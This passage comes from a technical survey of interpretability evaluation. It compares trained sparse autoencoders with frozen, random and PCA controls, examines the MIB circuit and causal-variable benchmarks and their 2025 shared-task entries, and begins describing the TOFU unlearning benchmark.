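Even the frozen decoder uses some information about the data. In the main results, its random directions come from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they tend to align with those in which activations vary a lot. When the directions were uniformly random instead, the decoder's explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

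The headline results make the controls look nearly as good as trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (the RAVEL test) and 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance. But these figures come from different controls. The table gives the scores for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160:

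| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single control comes close on every metric. The soft-frozen decoder is nearly level on interpretability and causal editing but trails on probing, while the frozen decoder is nearly level on probing but trails on causal editing. The headline probing gap of 0.03 is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin's audit required for a reliable difference. The audit found probing with five latents much less noisy, and on that measure the best control trails by 0.05.

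Korznikov and colleagues ran significance tests on 30 comparisons, covering two SAE designs, three layers from two models and five versions of the controls. Trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 on single-latent probing and in 20 on causal editing. With three seeds per SAE, the tests could easily have missed real differences in the other comparisons. The controls come surprisingly close, but the abstract's claim that they "match" trained SAEs is too strong.

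### What the controls could still learn

The frozen-decoder and frozen-encoder controls each train about 170 million weights, half of the network, so each is a baseline only for the half it keeps frozen.

Chanin's shuffling test showed that probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder is therefore a weak control for these two metrics, because the encoder still trains normally. Freezing the encoder is the relevant control, and it does much worse on interpretability. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing scores 0.5 and the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

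On single-latent probing, the frozen encoder scores 0.64, about the same as the 0.65 Karvonen and colleagues got from single raw entries of the activation vector at the same layer. The trained SAE scores only 0.72, so this metric has little room to separate a good SAE from a baseline.

Causal editing uses both the encoder and the decoder of the SAE, and freezing either one lowers the score substantially. An edit with no effect still scores near 0.5, the average of about 0 for changing the target fact and about 1 for leaving other facts alone, so the drop is larger than it looks. One frozen-decoder control on Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, while the trained SAE scored only 0.527.

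If we take 0.5 as the floor and the supervised method's score of 0.87 from SAEBench as the ceiling, the trained SAE on Gemma-2-2B covers 59% of the range, the frozen encoder 38%, and the frozen decoder 15%.

The soft-frozen decoder covers 62%, slightly more than the trained SAE. One explanation is that its directions can still move a long way. A cosine of 0.8 allows a rotation of about 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature. Rotating it towards that feature as far as the limit allows gives

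0.8 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 1.00 ≈ 0.62

since 0.6 is the sine of the angle whose cosine is 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the limit of any random start is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out exact alignment, but every latent could still line up partly with a useful direction.

At 0.95, one of the tighter cosine limits tested, the same calculation allows an alignment of only about 0.33, yet the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. Freedom to move within the limit therefore explains only part of the near-tie, and the freely trained encoder may explain much of the rest.

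The near-tie is good evidence that an SAE can score well on causal editing without directions that align with the model's features. It doesn't show that the trained SAE's directions are wrong, because two dictionaries can get the same score in different ways. The paper's conclusion has moved towards this view. According to a summary on Hugging Face of an earlier version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs "fail to reliably decompose neural network internals". In the later version, Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the metrics are insufficient and say they are critiquing evaluation rather than rejecting SAEs.

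### Training SAEs on random transformers

Another control randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. For one version, they replaced all the weights with noise of the same mean and variance. For another, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. For a third, they used the model's weights from before training.

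Heap and colleagues had a language model describe each latent they sampled, based on texts that activated it. The language model then saw texts with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marks were in the right places. On the largest Pythia model, SAEs from the trained and random versions got similar scores. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers fed the trained model a fresh random vector for each occurrence of a token.

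That last result helps explain the others. A random transformer scrambles each token's vector consistently, so an SAE can still learn a latent for a particular word. One latent from a randomized model responded to the word "tasks" in all its top examples, and the language model described it as responding to nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs. This description predicts well when the latent activates, although the transformer had learned nothing about tasks.

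Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If p_t is the share of the activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A latent that responds only to "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models but tended to stay lower in random ones. Trained models also had some latents with both high entropy and accurate descriptions, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts. High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract, since latents from the fresh-noise control had it too.

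Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average interpretability score doesn't show that an SAE has found learned computation. They explicitly leave open the possibility that SAEs capture something more from trained models than from random ones. In earlier work, Bricken and colleagues could tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones by their interpretability scores, and Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap between trained and random versions of their smaller models.

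Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B with several SAEBench metrics. SAEs from the trained model did much better than SAEs from the random model on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. Compared with raw activation entries, SAEs from the random model did about the same or worse on metrics that use labelled concepts, such as sparse probing, but much better on automated interpretability. SAEs from the random model scored higher than those from the trained model on targeted probe perturbation (TPP), but Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP across models because the probes start from different accuracies. Probes on the random model's full activations reached 84% accuracy, compared with 94% for the trained model, so much of what a probe finds is already in the text.

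Their interpretability test was based on which texts activate a latent rather than which tokens, and they suggest this may partly explain why their results differ. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* similarly summarized replies from Karvonen and other researchers as saying that the results are valid but partly explained by the scoring procedure.

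### PCA and the size of the budget

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a control that is fitted to the data but not optimized for sparsity. Its first component is the direction in which activations vary most, and each later component is the direction, perpendicular to all earlier ones, that captures the most remaining variation. There are as many components as entries in an activation vector, and using all of them reconstructs the vector perfectly.

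SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) fits PCA to 200 million activations and treats every component as a latent. On Gemma-2-2B, nearly all 2,304 components are active on every token, compared with 20 to 1,000 latents in the SAEs, so PCA's perfect reconstruction is no reason to prefer it to an SAE. The control is more useful in tests that limit the number of directions or examine them one at a time. In sparse probing, the SAEs' lead over PCA grew as the number of latents rose from one to five. Gemma Scope SAEs also scored much higher than principal components on automated interpretability.

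A fair test of reconstruction gives PCA and the SAE the same number of coefficients and accounts for the first principal component, which can dominate the result. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that this component held 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, because of extremely large values on a few tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it holds 99.89% of the variance. An SAE with 64 active latents explains 99.96% of the total variance in that model but leaves 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

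Delisle and Tan therefore compared methods on the variance outside the first component, giving each method 64 coefficients. Fixed PCA uses the next 64 components for every token. Adaptive PCA chooses the 64 largest coefficients separately for each token, a freedom that SAEs also have. The table shows the share left unexplained in five of the nine models they tested:

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | Trained SAE |
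|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74% | 64% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 47% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 43% | 21% |

The SAE did best in all nine models, leaving 39% to 67% as much unexplained as adaptive PCA did. The comparison still isn't perfectly even, because the SAE could choose from four times as many directions as PCA. However, the SAE's 64 latents also had to reconstruct the first component, while PCA could use all 64 coefficients for the rest.

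The second difference matters a lot in Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE with the first component removed, then added that component back afterwards. They allowed the SAE 63 latents plus one coefficient for the component, for a total of 64. The unexplained share fell from 32% to 20%.

Trained SAEs reconstruct activations better than PCA with the same budget and SAEs with frozen parts, which is good evidence that they learn real structure. But the synthetic test shows that an SAE can reconstruct well and still miss most of the true features, so it is unclear how many latents correspond to concepts the model uses.

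Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen controls alongside any new SAE design, with the same data and settings, and examining the gap on each metric separately. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU, so the controls add roughly 36 hours per comparison, or more with several seeds. PCA takes much less time. Delisle and Tan's evaluations of their linear baselines took 2 to 28 minutes per model, including measuring how SAE reconstructions affected the model's predictions.

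## Circuit and causal-variable benchmarks

MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, scores methods for finding which parts of a model carry out a narrow task. Its circuit track is for methods that find the components and connections behind the task. Its causal-variable track is for methods that find one intermediate quantity, such as the 1 that a person carries when adding 38 and 24. On circuits, the best methods do far better than random ones. On causal variables, a supervised method usually does best, and SAE latents do worse than the plain entries of the activation vector.

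### Tasks, models and counterfactual inputs

Both tracks share four tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model must supply the name that completes a sentence such as "After Anna and Ben arrived, Ben gave a book to". The second task is adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits. In the third, multiple-choice question answering (MCQA), the model must give the colour of an object after the prompt has stated it. The fourth is ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenge part. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them heavily, and MCQA and ARC because researchers had not, which helps to show whether methods work beyond the familiar cases. The causal-variable track adds RAVEL, the test of facts about cities that SAEBench also uses.

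The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, which range from 117 million to 8 billion parameters. The benchmark leaves out pairs of models and tasks where the model performs poorly, since it makes little sense to look for the mechanism behind a task that a model can't do. GPT-2 completes 92% of the IOI sentences correctly but answers only 6% of the MCQA questions correctly, so the benchmark includes it only for IOI.

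Every task has a public test set for quick trials and a private one. The amount of data varies a lot between tasks. IOI has 10,000 training examples, while MCQA has 110 training examples and 50 questions in each test set.

The benchmark also supplies counterfactual inputs, which are altered versions of each example. For the sentence about Anna and Ben, the one used in the circuit track would be "After Anna and Ben arrived, Carl gave a book to". Activation patching compares the two sentences in three steps:

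1. Run the model on the counterfactual sentence and save the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on the original sentence, but overwrite that component's activation with the saved one.
3. Let the model finish, and check how much its preference for "Anna" over "Ben" has changed.

If the preference fades, the component was helping the model identify Ben as the one giving the book. If nothing changes, the component either does nothing here or does something both sentences require, such as predicting that a name comes next.

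The counterfactual therefore largely determines what the task is. If the counterfactual replaced Anna with a random name instead, the same procedure would look for the components that make the model choose Anna over that name. Two researchers who used different counterfactuals could report different circuits for "IOI" and both be right. MIB fixes the counterfactuals for every example so that its scores are comparable.

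### Scoring a circuit

The components in MIB's circuits are units such as attention heads, and edges carry the output of one component to another. With counterfactual activations in place of everything outside the circuit, the benchmark measures m, the model's preference for the correct answer over an incorrect one, as the difference between their logits (the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens). The circuit's faithfulness is

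f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything overwritten. Suppose the full model prefers "Anna" by 5 logits, the overwritten model by 1 and the circuit by 3. The faithfulness is (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

Faithfulness can exceed 1, because some components push a model away from the right answer. A circuit that leaves them out prefers "Anna" more strongly than the full model does. Whether this is good depends on the purpose. Someone looking for the components that help with a task would welcome it, but someone trying to explain the model's actual behaviour would count it as an error. Researchers had used the word "faithfulness" for both aims, so Mueller and colleagues defined a separate metric for each. If C_k is a circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD) are

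CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Both are measured over many circuit sizes, so a method can't win just because its author picked a size that favors it.

The benchmark estimates both areas with the trapezoidal rule. It measures faithfulness at a few sizes, and multiplies the width of each gap between sizes by the average of the values at its two ends. Here is an invented method with faithfulness 0.1, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.0 when its circuits keep 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the edges:

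| Range of sizes | Width | Average f | Area for CPR | Average distance from 1 | Area for CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.009 | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.70 | 0.006 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.077 | 0.35 | 0.032 |
| 10% to 50% | 0.40 | 1.30 | 0.520 | 0.30 | 0.120 |
| 50% to 100% | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.600 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| Total | | | 1.20 | | 0.26 |

CPR is above 1 because the larger circuits outperform the full model. Even if the smaller circuits, those with 0.1% and 1% of the edges, had matched the full model perfectly, CMD would have fallen only from 0.26 to 0.23.

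MIB uses ten circuit sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. With these sizes, the trapezoidal rule gives the 50% circuit 40% of the total weight, and all the circuits of 1% or less a combined 1.4%. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 2% and below, but matched the model from 5% upwards, would have a CMD of 0.034. So a CMD of 0.03 is not evidence that a method can find a circuit small enough for a person to study, which is often the goal.

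By the same arithmetic, a method that recovered nothing at any smaller circuit size would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because the full model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition. Random circuits in GPT-2 get exactly these scores on IOI, so keeping a random half of the model's edges apparently recovers none of the behaviour.

### The circuit baselines

Most of the baselines score every edge, and the benchmark builds circuits from the highest-scoring edges. It ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so a single method yields two sets of circuits.

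The floor control is a set of random scores, averaged over three seeds. The most direct real method, exact patching, overwrites one edge at a time and measures how much m changes. It needs a separate model run for every edge, which takes too long on larger models. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that would have taken more than a week to run.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once. If a and a′ are the activations that an edge carries on the original and the counterfactual input, the estimated effect is

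(a − a′) × (gradient of m with respect to the receiving component's input)

This assumes that m changes linearly between the two inputs, which is often wrong. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG, a version with integrated gradients that averages the gradient over several points along the way. MIB uses five steps and includes two variants, one that interpolates between the two inputs and one that interpolates between the activations at each layer. The suite also has attribution methods that score components instead of edges.

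Information flow routes, which don't use counterfactuals, keep an edge if the vector that one component sends closely resembles the vector that the next one receives. The last baseline, uniform gradient sampling, learns a mask intended to preserve the model's output with as few edges as possible.

The table shows CMD for some of the combinations, where lower is better. The last column is a separate test, where higher is better.

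| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Gemma | IOI, Llama | ARC challenge, Llama | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
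| Component attribution with IG | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG on inputs is the best method overall. On GPT-2, five methods have CMD scores of 0.02 or 0.03, too close to distinguish them, but their CPR scores range from 0.97 for the learned mask to 2.30 for exact patching. Using integrated gradients lowers CMD on Qwen from 0.15 to 0.02, a clear improvement, but plain EAP does better on the ARC challenge questions.

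Scoring components does worse than scoring edges partly because the benchmark counts each included component as all of its outgoing edges, so circuits built from components reach the size limit quickly.

Exact patching does surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that EAP only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it was slow. This is a better explanation for the gap than their other point, that exact patching tests edges one at a time and may miss how they act together, because EAP has the same limitation. If the small sample is the cause, the score reflects what exact patching achieves with limited compute, and later authors shouldn't cite it as the best the method can do.

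Information flow routes have a worse CMD than random circuits in three of the cells above: Gemma and Llama on IOI, and Llama on the ARC challenge questions. Their CPR for Llama on IOI is 0.09. A CPR below 0.25 is possible only if some circuits have negative faithfulness, meaning they favour the right answer less than the fully overwritten model does. Both IOI results also hold on the private test set, but the ARC result doesn't, because information flow routes have a CMD of 0.53 there and random circuits have 0.75.

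The benchmark does put this method at a disadvantage. It tests every circuit by replacing activations in the rest of the model with counterfactual ones, and most of the other methods already use the same kind of counterfactual to choose their edges. When Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with average activations instead, its CMD on GPT-2 rose from 0.03 to 0.29. Some of the better methods' lead therefore comes from this match between how they choose edges and how the benchmark tests circuits.

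#### A model with a known circuit

The last column of the table avoids this problem. Following an earlier benchmark called InterpBench, Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer, with six layers and four attention heads per layer, to solve IOI using a circuit they had specified in advance. They could then use AUROC to measure how well each method's edge scores distinguish the circuit's edges from all the others.

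Random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little. Exact patching got 0.28. A small sample of examples wouldn't normally push the score so far below 0.5, because the added noise would pull it towards 0.5. A score of 0.28 means the method tended to rank the true edges below the false ones, and reversing its ranking would give 0.72, about the same as EAP. The problem seems to be systematic, perhaps in how the test treats edges with negative effects, but the paper doesn't establish the cause.

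Scoring methods against the known circuit also ranks them differently than CMD does. Information flow routes tie with EAP-IG on inputs at 0.71, and EAP does better with average activations (0.78) than with counterfactual ones (0.73). This could mean that CMD underrates methods that don't use counterfactuals, or that a tiny model trained to contain a particular circuit is a poor guide to ordinary models. One model isn't enough to decide between these explanations, but it does show that high faithfulness and finding the right edges don't always go together.

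### Circuit entries in the 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a shared task in 2025, and three teams entered the circuit track. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. One entry averaged the edge scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. Another used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns a mask. The third averaged all four sets of scores, and it did best. These are its results on the private test set:

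| | CMD, EAP-IG on inputs | CMD, combined entry | CPR, EAP-IG on inputs | CPR, combined entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.89 | 2.43 |
| IOI, Qwen | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.73 | 1.88 |
| MCQA, Qwen | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| Average | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.59 | 1.83 |

The average CPR rose by 0.24, with about three quarters of that coming from GPT-2, while the average CMD didn't change. The combined circuits are better at picking out edges that favour the right answer, but they describe the model's behaviour no more accurately than before. Mondorf and colleagues chose the edge-pruning settings that gave the lowest CMD minus CPR on the validation data, so they tuned their method directly for the benchmark's two scores. They covered only the three required combinations, and they couldn't exactly reproduce the published baselines on the public test set.

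Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how to build a circuit from them. They made three changes:

- They recomputed the scores on ten random resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. On IOI with GPT-2, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others.
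- They reserved a share of each circuit for edges with positive scores, because ranking purely by size can let in too many harmful ones.
- They replaced the usual greedy procedure, which adds one edge at a time, with an optimizer that looks for the connected circuit with the highest total score.

They picked the best combination for each metric on the validation data. On the public test sets, these combinations beat the greedy procedure in four of six cases on each metric, mostly by small amounts. CMD, where lower is better, fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294 on GPT-2 but rose from 0.0658 to 0.0760 on IOI with Gemma. The largest gain was on IOI with Qwen, where CPR rose from 2.27 to 2.51.

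In early experiments, the optimizer found circuits with much higher total scores than the greedy procedure did, but these circuits weren't much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the edge scores don't reflect the edges' true importance very well. If they are right, better ways of selecting edges won't help much until someone improves the scores.

Scores for nominally the same baseline also differed between papers. In Nikankin and colleagues' greedy version, EAP-IG had a CPR of 2.49 on GPT-2, compared with 1.85 in the MIB paper. On MCQA with Qwen, it had a CMD of 0.18, compared with 0.08. This may be because the two groups built their circuits differently. The gap between the two versions is larger than most of the gains over the baseline.

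Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their method had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI with GPT-2 but 0.57 with Qwen, where EAP-IG on inputs scored 0.02. Testing it only on GPT-2, the usual model for this task, would have been very misleading.

Arad and colleagues say all the entries match or beat even the strongest baselines, which is too generous. The path method's result on Qwen is one exception. Another is MCQA with Llama, where the edge-selection entry scored 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG on inputs. Their tables also seem to compare scores from different test sets. The entries' scores come from the private set, but the baseline scores match those Mueller and colleagues reported for the public set. The table shows the edge-selection entry ahead of EAP-IG on GPT-2 by 1.89 to 1.85, but EAP-IG also scored 1.89 on the private set. Some gains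 remain when both scores come from the private set, such as 2.39 against 2.04 on IOI with Llama.

No team covered every combination of task and model. There are no entries for the model with the known circuit, so it is unknown whether the entries with higher faithfulness are better at finding the true edges.

### Locating a single variable

The causal-variable track starts with a hypothesis about the steps a model takes. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model uses the method taught in school: add the ones digits, carry a 1 if the sum is ten or more, then add the tens digits and the carry. The track then tests whether some part of an activation plays the role of the carry.

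To test this, the benchmark intervenes on the school method and the language model in the same way and compares the results. For example, 38 + 24 has a carry, and the counterfactual 51 + 42 doesn't. In the school method, replacing the carry of 1 with the counterfactual's 0 changes the answer from 62 to 52. In the language model, a featurizer converts the activation into new coordinates, and the researcher specifies which ones are supposed to hold the carry. The benchmark copies those coordinates from the run on 51 + 42 into the run on 38 + 24, converts the result back into an activation and lets the model continue. If the model also answers 52, the pair counts as a match. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs that match.

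The choice of pairs matters here too. Suppose the counterfactual had been 31 + 21 = 52, which has the same tens digits as the original but no carry. A researcher who had mistakenly found the answer's tens digit instead of the carry would copy over a 5 and get 52, the same result as copying the carry. With 51 + 42, the same mistake copies over a 9 and produces 92 instead of 52.

Mueller and colleagues found that the carry seemed to appear in Llama's middle layers when the pairs differed only in the carry. This apparent success disappeared with randomly chosen pairs, so the method had probably found the tens digit instead.

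#### The featurizers

The simplest baseline copies the full activation vector. This transfers the variable if it is there, but also everything else the activation contains. Three more baselines learn a mask that selects which coordinates to copy. One uses single entries of the vector (neurons), one uses principal components, and one uses the latents of publicly available SAEs. The benchmark adds back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so reconstruction error can't explain a low score.

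Distributed alignment search (DAS) is trained to find a set of perpendicular directions such that copying the activation along them makes the model give the answer the hypothesis predicts. All the masks use the same kind of supervision, but they can only choose among existing directions. Mueller and colleagues expected DAS to perform best and treat it as a reference ceiling for methods whose features come from unlabelled data.

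For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis has two variables, the position of the right option and the letter at that position. It holds that the model works out the position first and then looks up the letter. If the right option is third in the counterfactual question, copying only the position should make the model answer with the letter of the third option in the original question.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. The first number averages over layers, and the number in brackets is for the best layer.

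| Method | Letter, MCQA, Qwen | Letter, ARC easy, Gemma | Position, ARC easy, Gemma | Country, RAVEL, Llama | Carry, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 86 (95) | 88 (94) | 76 (88) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Masked neurons | 46 (94) | 82 (99) | 63 (80) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Masked principal components | 22 (76) | 78 (98) | 64 (81) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) |
| Masked SAE latents | – | 70 (89) | 54 (70) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
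| Full vector | 35 (99) | 63 (100) | 43 (74) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

Mueller and colleagues made 16 comparisons between SAE latents and neurons on these tasks, and SAE latents had a lower average in all of them. This agrees with the AxBench results but, like the probing results, provides little evidence about using SAEs for discovery.

Some of the baselines could probably do better. Mueller and colleagues didn't search thoroughly for good settings, and they suspect that about 100 training examples were too few to compute useful principal components for MCQA.

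#### Best layer and average layer

The full vector's best-layer score for finding the answer letter is 100% with Gemma on ARC, ahead of DAS at 94%, but that result is guaranteed. At the last token of the last layer, the activation directly determines the model's answer, so copying all of it from the counterfactual run must produce the counterfactual's answer, even if the method has located nothing.

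Averaged over layers, the full vector drops to 63% with Gemma, while DAS stays at 88%. The contrast is sharper for Qwen on MCQA, where DAS and masked neurons score almost the same at their best layers (95% and 94%) but average 86% and 46%. DAS can separate the letter from the rest of the activation at most layers, while the neuron mask can do so only at some.

The average can also mislead, because a variable may exist only in part of the model. For example, the carry can't appear before the model has read both numbers. A method that correctly finds nothing in the layers without the variable gets a lower average than one that gets the expected answer everywhere. The average therefore favours powerful featurizers, including any powerful enough to supply the variable themselves.

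Every method does poorly on the carry variable. Results are at chance in Gemma and show only faint signs of a carry in Llama. Llama treats a multi-digit number as a single token, while Gemma reads one digit at a time, which may explain the difference. Mueller and colleagues think the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that no set of linear directions can capture. They hope that more complex featurizers will find it.

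### Featurizers that are too powerful

The only team to enter the causal-variable track of the shared task, Hirlimann and colleagues, tried more complex featurizers. They submitted two extensions of DAS. The non-linear one adds a small neural network during training:

h = GeLU(W_u x), x̂ = tanh(W_d h)

Here x holds the features, W_u and W_d are learned weights, and GeLU and tanh are functions that bend a straight-line relationship. The other entry, called orthogonal, leaves out the network and applies only tanh. Arad and colleagues report these averages over layers for Llama:

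| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, RAVEL | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country, RAVEL | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language, RAVEL | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Carry, arithmetic | 54 | 53 | – |

An edit that changes nothing scores about 50 on RAVEL, as in SAEBench. DAS scores only 8 points above that on countries, and both new featurizers score 20 points above it. DAS was meant to provide an upper bound on scores, but that bound was evidently too low.

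Another explanation is that the featurizers do some of the computation credited to the model. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some featurizer matches one to the other perfectly. The two most important assumptions are that every layer's activations contain enough information to identify the input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that would produce it. An unrestricted featurizer can then work out the input from the activation, calculate the algorithm's variable itself and, after the swap, choose an activation that leads to the required answer. A perfect match obtained this way is not evidence of how the network solves the task.

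The proof shows only that such a featurizer exists, not that training would find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They used Pythia language models and tested a simple hypothesis about IOI, that the model checks whether the names come in the order "A and B, A gave" or "A and B, B gave". With an eight-layer network as the featurizer, interchange intervention accuracy was close to 100% throughout the training of a 410-million-parameter model, even when its weights were still random. The model started to learn the task only at around step 3,000.

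When Sutter and colleagues restricted the featurizer to linear maps, as DAS does, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. That suggests linear featurizers are safer, though not fully reliable, since their accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's. A linear featurizer will also miss any variable that the model stores in a non-linear form.

The shared-task entries may be less worrying than this. Hirlimann and colleagues used a much smaller network than Sutter and colleagues did, and only during training, whereas the theorem concerns featurizers that are still non-linear during the swap. Their simpler entry did as well as the non-linear one on RAVEL, so the extra power didn't produce the gain. The simpler entry also failed to improve on DAS for the carry, where an invented variable would have had the most room to raise the score, but nobody entered the non-linear featurizer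 for that task.

New test data also offers some protection. In one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, and accuracy was low, apparently because the featurizer had learned facts about particular names. MIB's private IOI set also uses new names, but the team didn't enter its featurizers for IOI.

Arad and colleagues cite Sutter's result and say the field needs more controls to confirm that a featurizer isolates something the model really contains. MIB uses random circuits as a floor control for circuits, which is suitable. For causal variables, its only floor is the full vector, which shows what score is possible without separating one variable from another, but not what a featurizer can score when the variable is absent.

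The benchmark lacks a control that Heap and colleagues used for SAEs, a copy of the model with random weights. Researchers would train the same featurizer on this copy with the same examples. If a featurizer scored 70 on Llama and 68 on the random copy, the 70 would mostly reflect the featurizer. A score of 50 on the copy would make the 12-point gain over DAS much more convincing. The benchmark would need a small change to allow this control, because it currently drops every example the model gets wrong, and a random model gets nearly all of them wrong.

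Probing researchers faced the same problem earlier and developed a control that works on the trained model. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks (2019) replace the real labels with arbitrary ones to measure how much a probe can memorize. Sutter and colleagues note that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts had already adapted the idea to causal methods in CausalGym, a benchmark published a year before MIB.

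## Unlearning benchmarks and the methods bundled with them

The natural test of an unlearned model is to compare it with a retain model, but training one usually takes too much compute. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison practical by using invented authors, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. Larger suites now rank the common methods, but the rankings depend heavily on how each suite combines its scores.

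### Authors who don't exist

For TOFU, GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. No language model could have read about them before. The benchmark has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on all 4,000 questions until it can answer most of them.
2. Take 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10% of the data) as the forget set.
3. Apply the unlearning method to the fine-tuned model.
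4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the other authors only, and compare the two.

The copy in step 4 is the retain model, and it needs only a short fine-tuning run.

The comparison uses a "truth ratio" for each question in the forget set:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer

One invented author writes historical fiction. A model trained on text about her gives "historical fiction" a much higher probability than "romance", so the ratio of the wrong answer's probability to the correct answer's is low. A model that hasn't seen that text gives the two answers closer probabilities, so the ratio is higher. Each probability is adjusted for the answer's length. Rewording the correct answer helps detect models that have lost only the original phrasing.

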